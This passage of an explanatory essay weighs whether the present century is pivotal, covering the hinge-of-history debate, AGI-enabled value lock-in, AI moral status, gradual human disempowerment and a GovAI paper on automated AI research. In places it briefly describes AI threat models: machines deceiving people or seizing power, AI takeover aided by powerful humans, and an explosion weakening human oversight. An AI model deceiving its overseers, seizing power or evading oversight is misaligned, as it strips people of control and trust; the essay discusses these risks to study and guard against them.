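He also objected that the answer Laplace's rule gives depends on whether one starts counting at the origin of mammals, of humans or of computing. He added that the rule works badly for superlatives in general. The first person ever to live would have to give herself an even chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there were only ever three people, their chances of being the strongest would add up to three-quarters, but they should add up to one because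 one of the three has to be the strongest.

Ord conceded that he wouldn't apply the rule to strength in a population of known size, and that he offered the exact figures mainly as an illustration. He held more firmly that the prior should fall over time, but accepted that this alone establishes neither his conclusion nor MacAskill's. MacAskill agreed that early people are more likely to be influential, but thought Ord's prior fell too steeply. In his later paper, he called the proposal a red herring and treated our early position as evidence to weigh after setting the prior.

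Ord's best argument, which doesn't depend on Laplace's rule, is that if humanity died out next century, it wouldn't be surprising for this century or the next to be the most influential. A prior that makes it almost impossible for either century to be the most influential therefore makes extinction next century almost impossible too. An assumption about how long civilisation might last is a poor reason to believe extinction is that unlikely.

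### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, traces the problem to MacAskill's wording. MacAskill's version of the claim includes the assumption that humanity will have a vast future, so anyone who knew that version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. But Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it.

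Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* future is vast. This changes the calculation. If N is the number of centuries still to come, including this one, the prior should be the average of 1/N over the possible futures, and this can be very different from 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that N is a million. The average of N is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of one in 900,000. The correct figure is:

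0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.1

The prior is one in ten. Mogensen leaves past centuries out of it because nobody can send resources to them, so they don't affect whether to spend now or save for later.

Nearly all of this 10 per cent comes from the case in which this century is humanity's last. In that case saving for the future would be pointless, but it doesn't follow that anyone could prevent the catastrophe. The correction also raises the prior less if an intelligence explosion locks in values without killing everyone. Enormous numbers of people might then live under those values, so N would be large and MacAskill's prior would still be tiny.

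MacAskill's second argument is based on past trends. A well-educated European in 1600 thought that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. He would have done more good by passing his resources on to us than by trying to improve the long-run future himself. People in the future will probably know much more than we do, so we should expect them to be more influential than we are.

Mogensen replies that the line between direct spending and investment is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. Even if the line were clear, a rise in the good direct spending can do would not favour saving if the good saving can do had risen just as fast. Mogensen concludes only that MacAskill has failed to make his case, and grants that writers who believe in a hinge of history have been even less clear about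 what they mean.

The argument from growing knowledge still has some force, given how little anyone knows about which work on AI will help. But if an intelligence explosion happens in 2040, people in 2200 can't influence it, however wise they are.

### Growth that cannot last

Holden Karnofsky, a former co-head of Open Philanthropy, argues in *This Can't Go On* that this period is unusual whatever one thinks about AI. He imagines the world economy growing by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, which would make it about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He calls this imaginable but wouldn't bet on it. He thinks growth will more probably slow down, speed up until it reaches its limits, or end in a collapse. Growth could continue at today's pace for only about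 eighty more centuries, so this century is likely to be among the eighty or so fastest-growing of all time.

MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument against his own view, since decisive technologies are more likely to appear when technology is changing fast. He says that anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls in the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, 10 per cent gives each century a one in 1,000 chance of being the most influential, a thousand times the prior he started with.

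Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reaches the same figure by supposing a 10 per cent chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years. His own estimate is a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the "most important century", roughly meaning that AI or something like it takes over as the main force in world events and shapes such a civilisation for billions of years. He acknowledges that this is about a hundred times his starting point and that evidence about AI has to justify the difference. By the odds formula, that evidence needs a likelihood ratio of between about 180 and 430.

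The two men are closer than their priors suggest. If we start from a prior of one in 1,000 and apply MacAskill's ratio of 100, we get about 9 per cent. Some of the evidence has improved since they wrote, because researchers now have data on how much AI speeds up AI research. But those data don't show whether an intelligence explosion would make anyone's values permanent or whether people could steer it.

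Karnofsky warns against any way of reasoning that would reliably lead people in the most important century to conclude that they lived in some other one. A low prior alone does not do this, because strong evidence can overcome it. The warning does apply to anyone who combines a prior of one in a million with a rule that evidence about the future can never have a likelihood ratio above 100, because no such evidence could then convince them that their century was the most important.

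The growth argument applies equally to the next several dozen centuries, which weakens it as evidence that this one is special. Karnofsky wrote a separate piece, *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, because enough readers had asked why a limit thousands of years away should matter today. *This Can't Go On* claims only "some chance" that this century is the most remarkable. MacAskill adds that rapid change may reduce people's influence over the long-run future, because their plans soon go out of date.

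### Influential enough to act on

Most of this dispute is about how the present ranks among all centuries. Out of a million centuries, exactly one is the most influential and exactly ten are in the top ten, so the prior probability that ours is one of them is low. But we can't determine by counting how many centuries are influential enough for people living in them to do a great deal of good, which could be ten in a million or half of them.

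Work on an intelligence explosion can deserve priority now even if the present is not the most influential time. It has to do more good than the same work on other questions, and more than the same resources would do if people saved them. Suppose that $1 million does 100 units of good now and would do 150 in 2200, and that a fund can only keep its value until then. If there is a 40 per cent chance that an explosion or a war wipes out the fund first, saving the money does 90 units of good on average. Spending it now is better, even though 2200 is the more influential time. If the fund grew quickly, saving could be better.

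MacAskill accepts that only times to which people can pass resources matter for the decision. He therefore considers a weaker claim, that people today are among the most influential of the next thousand years. He finds this more plausible but still unlikely, and says that an even more influential time in the future would be a reason to save for it. That is true only if the savings would survive until then and still be useful. In the 2019 post, he thought it plausible that a credence of just 0.1 per cent in the hinge claim would justify putting significant resources into whatever would be best if it were true.

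Some arguments for priority depend on the present being the most influential time, or close to it. If the first superintelligence will settle the whole future, and people can decide what it values, then this is the most influential time. MacAskill infers that anyone who finds that conclusion incredible must reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account. But they could reject it by doubting that the outcome would be permanent or that people could control it, while still expecting an intelligence explosion. A low prior for our influence is therefore only weak evidence against an explosion.

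### If the explosion comes in a later century

If an intelligence explosion were centuries away, MacAskill's case for saving would be much stronger. His conclusion hardly changes whether the most influential time comes in one century or in ten, since either way people now should pass resources on to those who will live through it. If investments returned one percentage point more than the growth rate of the world economy, a fund's share of that economy would rise sevenfold in 200 years. The people who inherited the fund would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with.

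If the intelligence explosion comes late, work tied to today's systems would lose most of its value. MacAskill similarly argues that someone who worried about AI several decades ago could do little about it, partly because nobody knew how successful deep learning would be. But he allows that generations before the explosion could still matter a great deal if they prevented extinction or shaped the values of the people alive at the time of a lock-in. With a late explosion, those would be better uses of effort now than preparing for the explosion directly.

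The date of an intelligence explosion is uncertain. Later generations could still prepare for one in 2300, but only people alive now could prepare for one in 2035. This is a reason to give the early date more attention than its probability alone would justify, provided that people can do something useful about it.

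## Which other questions about the future of intelligence matter without an explosion?

If AI improved steadily for the next two centuries without an intelligence explosion, five questions about the long-run future would still need answers: whether anyone could make their values permanent, how good a surviving civilisation would be, which artificial minds matter morally, who will hold power, and how far intelligence can spread.

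Most of these questions would stay the same in an explosion, but people would have much less time to answer them. The question about power would change more, because people could lose control to whoever got ahead first, rather than through millions of ordinary decisions as they could without an explosion.

### Could anyone make their values permanent?

Lock-in would require a group or machine to fix its values or institutions so firmly that they would very probably last for an extremely long time. No state or religion has come close, because the people who run institutions grow old, quarrel and change their minds, and their successors want different things.

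In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. Computers can copy information exactly and correct errors in the copies, so an institution could preserve a detailed statement of its values, or a whole digital mind that holds them. AI officials would not age, and the institution could check each new one against the stored original before giving it any authority. If a rule later became ambiguous, someone could restart the original mind and ask what the rule meant. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could competently pursue almost any values for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if it started with enough power to defend itself.

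MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that religions and states can survive for centuries partly because people copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged, and that AI could make it possible to copy an entire regime in the same way. But courts have drawn new rights from the unchanged words of old constitutions, so copying a text exactly does not fix how people will interpret it. A stored mind would fix more than a text does. However, a mind from the year 2100, restarted in the year 50,000, would have to learn about the world before it could judge anything, and what it learned might change its values.

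The argument also concerns what technology would allow, and nobody has yet run an institution this way. Karnofsky's case for a "most important century" depends on lock-in, and in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls lock-in one of its weakest parts. He called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy", and the only technical support he could cite was a set of informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* argues for it much more fully, but can't show that anyone will want to run an institution this way or get the chance.

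None of the steps depends on how quickly AI becomes capable enough. A dictator with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy could stop worrying about coups whether the technology took three years or a century to develop. Other tools that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe might need even less advanced technology. AI could search surveillance footage for dissenters, and a believer could use neuroscience to make their own faith harder to lose, then do the same to their children.

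If progress were slow, several states might acquire these tools at about the same time. Each might then entrench its own regime, but competition between the states would still force some changes. A single worldwide lock-in would therefore be less likely, but it would still be possible, because the major powers could agree to form a world government and use AI to enforce its constitution. With no outside rivals, that constitution might last for an extremely long time, even if everyone came to regret it.

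### How good would a surviving future be?

Much of the work on existential risk aims to prevent futures with almost no value, such as one in which everybody dies. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, asks how good the future would be if people avoided all of those. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, define two quantities. Surviving, S, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, measured here as a share of the value of the best future they could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

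MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add two percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add seventy-two, or thirty-six times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much as making survival certain.

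The ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S). The first three rows of this table use MacAskill's values, and the last two assume that surviving futures are better than he thinks.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
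| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

The argument therefore depends on F being low. MacAskill thinks it is low because a flourishing future is a narrow target, which people are unlikely to hit by default. Most people asked to describe a utopia would imagine something like present society without its worst faults and with plenty of what they already want. He thinks such a world might be only slightly better than today's, compared with the best one possible. It might also contain a serious wrong that its citizens didn't notice. For example, they could have ended poverty and disease by using the labour of billions of digital minds that suffered.

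A figure of 10 per cent is hard to defend, though, because it is a share of the value of the best feasible futures, and MacAskill says we should assume we have almost no idea what those would look like. The figure also depends on people's values. If a future with a thousand times as many happy people is a thousand times as good, a pleasant civilisation that stays on Earth achieves almost none of the value it could have. Someone who thinks little is missing once everyone alive has an excellent life might put F at 90 per cent, which would make survival the larger problem.

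The ratio compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. In the first row, a year of work on flourishing would be as valuable as a year on survival if it closed one thirty-sixth as large a share of its gap. MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably less tractable but more neglected, since almost everyone already wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe. He considers tractability the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

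He also argues that the futures saved by work on survival are probably worse than average, because a world that barely escapes catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated. If those futures were worth 5 per cent instead of 10, the first row's gain from making survival certain would halve.

Without an explosion, F, the value of the future if we survive, would matter just as much, and perhaps more. If catastrophe were less likely without an explosion, S, the chance that we survive, would be higher, and most of the remaining room for improvement would be in F. But improvements made now might not last, because later generations would have centuries to undo them, along with our mistakes. MacAskill's practical aim takes some account of this. He wants society to reach "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people can still choose among many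 futures. This would be worth aiming for at any speed of AI progress.

### Which artificial minds matter, and how many could there be?

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. People disagree about which animals have it and why, and there is no agreed test for machines. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have moral status in the near future. They argue that a system might have it by being conscious, so that things could feel good or bad to it, or by being "robustly agentic", able to set and pursue its own goals in a sophisticated way. Some philosophers think robust agency would be enough without consciousness.

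Long and colleagues argue that AI companies should assess their systems and prepare policies because nobody can confidently rule out that an existing system qualifies, though they don't claim that any does. Companies have begun to take small precautions. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had welfare that such conversations could harm.

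Uploading a human brain into a computer also raises the question of whether the upload would be the same person. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers considers several procedures. Suppose surgeons replaced 1 per cent of a man's brain with equivalent circuits every month, and he remained conscious and kept his memories throughout. It would be hard to name a month in which he died. But if a machine scanned him without harming him and switched on a digital copy, both would exist, and it seems natural to say that only the biological man was the original. Chalmers regards gradual replacement as the safest way to upload. Whether someone would survive a faster method that destroyed the brain depends on which of these cases it more closely resembles.

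Similar problems would arise for minds that had never been human. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what counts as death for a being that can split into several copies and later be restored from a saved file. They also ask how much weight thousands of almost identical minds should have. The most obvious voting rule, one vote for each running copy, would give most political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

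The number of AI systems could become very large without an explosion. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the world's capacity to run AI systems of a given ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because the supply of chips was growing 2.5-fold and the systems were becoming ten times as efficient. If there were 100,000 systems that could each do the work of a human researcher, and their number grew at this rate, they would outnumber people in the fourth year. If their number only doubled every year, this would take seventeen years. These figures measure work, so they don't show how many of the systems, if any, would have interests.

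Asking AI systems whether they are sentient wouldn't settle the question, because companies have reasons to distort the answer in both directions. Customers will pay for a companion that appears to have feelings. A company that wants to avoid awkward questions can train a system to deny that it is sentient or to say that it enjoys serving people. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which are bred for rapid growth and have no say in how they live.

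Ignoring the interests of conscious machines could cause suffering on an enormous scale, while granting property and political rights to machines that had no interests would give up human influence for nothing. Protecting machines' interests and protecting people sometimes call for the same policy. A machine that can pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive people or seize power, so certain freedoms might make people safer. But the same freedoms would leave the machine in a stronger position if it did turn against them.

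If progress is slow, researchers will have longer to study consciousness before there are large numbers of digital workers, but companies and consumers will also have longer to get used to cheap digital labour. Factory farming became established over decades, and the slow pace didn't protect the animals.

### Who holds power when change is gradual?

AI could become able to do most of what people do without any machine or company suddenly seizing control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

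Kulveit and colleagues first explain why societies serve people as well as they do. People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep a large part of the population reasonably educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

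AI could end the dependence of firms and states on people one task at a time. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that insists on human officers may fall behind its rivals. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to invest in its citizens. An automated police force has no officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources, as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't need to tax their people.

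People might not feel poorer at first. If the economy grew tenfold while the share paid in wages fell from 60 to 6 per cent, total wages would stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues call this decline in workers' share relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that many could no longer afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop this even if they noticed it, because power in one part of society can be used to gain power in another. The tobacco industry used its profits to influence governments and public attitudes for decades, and companies that gained from replacing people could do the same. This shows that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with rentier states, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained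 one. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so its example may not apply to a state that no longer needs people for such work.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the whole scenario oversimplifies how society works. It includes feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out feedback that would hold it back. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it, so it would be historically strange for a society to slide into powerlessness without serious conflict.

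This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default. It is weaker against the claim that disempowerment is possible, because conflict doesn't always restore influence to the people losing it. The resistance that Jedlička expects would also have to come early, because a general strike is a serious threat while the economy needs workers and almost no threat afterwards. He thinks it might come early, since people react to what they expect as well as to what happens. For example, a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing. Similarly, the expectation of a technological singularity could cause an abrupt break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", even if the technological one never arrived.

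Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are more confident that people will stay in control. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to change society profoundly. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that AI has its effects when people deploy it, at the end of a long process. Developers have to turn a capable model into a useful product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step can be slow. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

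Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens within a few years, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement. They reply that an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They also think that controlling AI systems isn't particularly hard and doesn't require giving them the right goals first.

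Neither side relies on an intelligence explosion, and both think what happens during deployment matters most. They disagree about how much choice people will have then. Narayanan and Kapoor see many points at which people can intervene, while Kulveit and colleagues expect those who do to lose out to competitors. Slow adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view because it gives people time, but a process that takes fifty years could still leave people with little influence. The two works also have different time horizons. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will follow the world they describe, so they can't rule out gradual disempowerment later on.

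One of their predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. This bears on how long people could compete with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The result suggests that AI can shift stubborn beliefs. But it doesn't test the prediction, because it doesn't show that GPT-4 did better than a trained person would have, and giving up a conspiracy theory isn't acting against one's own interests.

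Alexander had objected that evolution never pushed human forecasting ability to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes skill with tools, among them AI, so people will improve as the tools do. That may be true of performance, but people who perform better with AI aren't necessarily in control. A minister who can match a rival government only by following an AI system's advice depends on it in the way that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

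With an intelligence explosion, the main question would instead be who controlled the most capable systems during a short period. A company or a head of government might use them to seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come before the risk of a takeover by AI itself, because AI could take over more easily with the help of people who already have power. Protections against gradual disempowerment, such as taxes that spread the income from AI, would do little to stop a coup.

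### How far can intelligence grow and spread?

Ord's ceilings concern how capable AI systems can become. A separate question is how much intelligence the universe can support in total, and who will get to use it. The answer depends partly on the laws of physics, which an intelligence explosion can't change.

Waste heat is one limit on energy production on Earth. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people produce about 0.01 per cent as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun. If fusion power grew until it produced half as much energy as sunlight provides, its waste heat alone would warm the Earth by tens of degrees. Energy production would have to increase 5,000-fold to reach that point. This would take about 430 years at 2 per cent growth a year, but a little over twelve years if production doubled every year during an explosion.

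Far more energy is available beyond the Earth, which catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Interstellar settlement also looks physically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light, one for each galaxy that people could possibly reach, would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Each galaxy contains around 100 billion stars. The energy figure is a minimum that excludes the energy needed to stop the probes on arrival, and nobody knows how to build a one-kilogram machine that could start a civilisation.

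The speed of light would still limit what such a civilisation could do together. Even at that speed, a trip to most reachable galaxies would take about 30 billion years, and a message takes about 100,000 years to cross our own. No single mind could make quick decisions for a whole galaxy, so anyone who wanted the same values everywhere would have to send them out with the first settlers. The earliest settlers may have a lasting advantage, because star systems seem easier to defend than to attack.

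In *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003), the historian of astronomy Steven Dick argued, without assuming an intelligence explosion, that most intelligence in the universe may already be artificial. He reasoned that if other civilisations exist, many could be millions or billions of years older than ours, and that over such periods culture changes a society far more than biology does. He also proposed the intelligence principle, which holds that societies will improve intelligence whenever they can, because those that don't will be at a disadvantage.

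Dick's argument depends only on long-lived civilisations and a tendency that rarely fails, but either could be missing. We have observed no other civilisations, and a society might decide not to build its successors, as Chalmers recognised when he listed lack of motivation among his defeaters. But if Dick is right, intelligence could become overwhelmingly artificial even if it took a hundred thousand years, and the question of which artificial minds matter would then apply to almost every mind.

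### What an explosion would do to the timetable

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the past century happening ten times faster. In this version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts thirty-one hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

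If inventions and crises came faster, people would still think and learn at the same speed, and elections would come no more often. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the twentieth century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would face the same inventions and crises with a tenth of the time to understand them.

This compression doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, a century of progress in a decade needs research effort to grow about 600-fold, or perhaps 10,000-fold if experiments and equipment hold it back. Even in their conservative scenario, with no feedback loop in software, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year after it matches the human effort, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade. Their estimate assumes that a very large increase in thinking can make up for scarce experiments, which is uncertain for the reasons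 that apply to bottlenecks in AI research. Still, rejecting an intelligence explosion isn't enough to conclude that these decisions will be spread over centuries.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow deployment is somewhat reassuring. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt what researchers discover in a year, and the hard decisions about those uses would then also come slowly. The argument is less reassuring about weapons, which governments can adopt quickly in a crisis, or about digital minds, which would exist as soon as someone ran the program.

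### Which decisions can wait for better advisers?

An explosion that produced difficult problems might also produce AI systems able to solve them. This suggests that people should work only on making superintelligence safe, because if they fail, it will take over and nothing else they prepared will matter. A safe superintelligence can also give them better advice on digital minds or space law than anyone could give today.

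MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs that an AI system will soon find much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late in an explosion. But they think early work is worthwhile in any of three cases:

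- The problem will arise before AI is able to help with it.
- The problem may come later, but an opportunity to deal with it will close before then.
- The work would make good AI advice available sooner, to more people, or in a form that decision-makers will use.

An attempt to seize power meets the first condition. A group could use AI of only moderate ability to take over a country. When superintelligence arrived, the group would control that too, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

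Opportunities can close for several reasons. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules tend to persist. The last significant international agreement on space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources that superintelligence makes available to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, because 20 per cent would already give them most of what they wanted.

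There is also reason for caution, because a bad early rule about digital minds or space could last as long as a good one. Temporary or conditional rules reduce this risk. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could take effect only once an explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's.

Many civil servants who handle sensitive information can't use the best AI models, so a government could miss out on excellent advice those models could give. Politicians may also ignore AI advice they dislike, as they already do with advice from human experts. Officials who have spent years learning when an AI adviser is reliable will be better able to use one in a crisis.

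The test often divides the five questions into a theoretical part that can wait and a practical part that needs attention now. Later researchers can work out what makes a system conscious, but they can't undo the suffering of minds that people create in the meantime. People don't need to describe the best possible future now, as long as they avoid decisions that would rule it out. Researchers could still study the physical limits on space settlement in a thousand years, but the first probes could determine who owns a star system.

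The same test is useful if there is no explosion. People would then leave problems to wiser descendants instead of machines, and would have to ask which choices those descendants could still reverse. In the table, "independent" means that a question stays much the same whether or not there is an explosion.

| Question | Main effect of an explosion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone make their values permanent? | Made more urgent | Lock-in needs capable AI at any speed, but an explosion could give one group the tools before its rivals had them |
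| How good would a surviving future be? | Independent | The room for improvement remains either way, though an explosion could bring forward choices that affect it |
| Which artificial minds matter, and how many could there be? | Made more urgent | The number of minds could grow before anyone agreed on how to treat them |
| Who holds power? | Changed in content | A slow loss of influence would give way to a contest over the most capable systems |
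| How far can intelligence grow and spread? | Limits independent; settlement made more urgent | Physics stays the same, but the first settlers could claim resources much sooner |

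## How should effort be divided between an explosion and the other questions?

A government or foundation can fund both preparation for an intelligence explosion and work on lock-in, digital minds and the distribution of power, so the practical problem is how much each should get. On moderate assumptions, someone who gives an explosion a 10 per cent probability should want about a third of the total effort to go to preparing for it. But that share depends heavily on the assumptions, most of which nobody has measured.

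### The value of the next unit of effort

Charitable funders often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. These terms can be vague, but they have a precise version:

- Importance is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem, such as 1 per cent.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve by increasing the effort on it by a given proportion.
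- Neglectedness is how large a proportional increase one more unit of effort would be. One extra researcher adds 10 per cent to a field of ten people, but only 0.1 per cent to a field of a thousand.

Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that one more unit of effort would do. The unit should go where it would do the most good, which may not be the most important problem. Suppose that one problem is ten times as important as another and equally tractable, but already has a hundred times as many people working on it. An extra person would do ten times as much good on the less important problem.

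Each extra unit of effort on a question usually does less good than the last, because people do the most useful work first. Effort is therefore best divided so that an extra unit would do equal good on every question. If it would do more good on one question than on another, moving some effort to that question would be an improvement.

### A worked division

Suppose effort is divided between an explosion and one rival question, such as which artificial minds matter morally, and that the rival question is equally important whether or not an explosion happens. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort on a question brings the same gain. Going from ten researchers to twenty then helps as much as going from a thousand to two thousand.

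With logarithmic returns, the value of the next unit is the question's weight divided by the effort already going into it. For this value to be equal on both questions, effort has to be proportional to weight. If the rival has a weight of 1, and an explosion has a probability p and five times the stakes, the weight of the explosion is 5p. Its share of the effort should be:

5p ÷ (5p + 1)

At a probability of 10 per cent, this is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. At 2 per cent it is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is about 71 per cent.

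The assumption about how quickly returns diminish affects the result as much as the probability does. The table changes only this assumption and keeps the stakes the same.

| Returns to effort | Explosion's share at 10% probability | Share at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% |
| Gains rise with the square root of effort | 20% | 1% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 9% |
| The unsolved part shrinks in inverse proportion to effort | 41% | 24% |

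With constant returns, all the effort should go to the question with the larger weight, which here is the rival. The faster returns diminish, the more evenly effort should be spread. With logarithmic returns, every question gets some effort, however improbable it is, because the first unit of effort is infinitely valuable. This is a quirk of the formula, not a reason to work on every remote possibility.

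The division depends just as much on the figure for the stakes. Someone who thinks an explosion has a thousand times the stakes of the rival question would give it 95 per cent of the effort even at a probability of only 2 per cent. This raises again the objections to multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes. The calculation also assumes that the two questions are equally tractable. If competition between AI companies meant that doubling the preparation for an explosion achieved only a fifth as much as doubling the work on the other question, the explosion's share at 10 per cent probability would fall from a third to 9 per cent.

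These shares apply to everyone's effort combined, so an individual donor has to consider what others are spending. Suppose others spend 100 units on the rival and 10 on an explosion, and a new donor has 40 to give. At a probability of 10 per cent, an explosion should get a third of the total of 150, or 50 units, so the donor should spend all 40 on it. At 2 per cent, an explosion should get about 14 units, so the donor should spend about 4 on it and the rest on the rival.

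### The window for action

The most prominent recent call for more effort is a September 2026 paper from GovAI. Its more than twenty authors include Alan Chan of GovAI, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026).

Chan and his co-authors begin their argument for urgency with software, because better software can be used in research much sooner than better chips can. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of them. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI's capacity would supply the work of about 20 million researchers.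 Chan and his co-authors say this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

They then estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, using a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The study's central estimates of r, the returns to research, are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. With the averages from that study, AI progress would become ten times faster than today about seventeen months after full automation, if there were no other bottlenecks.

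That calculation is fragile, as GovAI's paper acknowledges. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, so more chips may have made possible some of the gains attributed to software. The evidence on whether experiments would run short of computing power is mixed, and there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Chan and his co-authors also accept Cunningham's conclusion that the productivity gains from AI are still too small, though they think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They don't put a probability on an explosion.

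They are similarly cautious about the consequences. An explosion could bring new technologies faster than society can adapt, weaken human oversight of AI and give one company or state a decisive advantage. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. But AI systems could also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before everything else, which would give people time to respond, and AI could speed up research on safety.

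The paper makes three recommendations to policymakers:

- **Get visibility into automated AI R&D.** Companies could have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast capabilities are rising, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies.
- **Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion.** GovAI's summary suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, isolated networks for AI research, and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. Governments should also develop ways to verify international agreements before they need them.
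- **Prepare society to adapt.** Governments could write emergency plans, pay for medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and give citizens and legislatures the tools to detect unlawful uses of AI.

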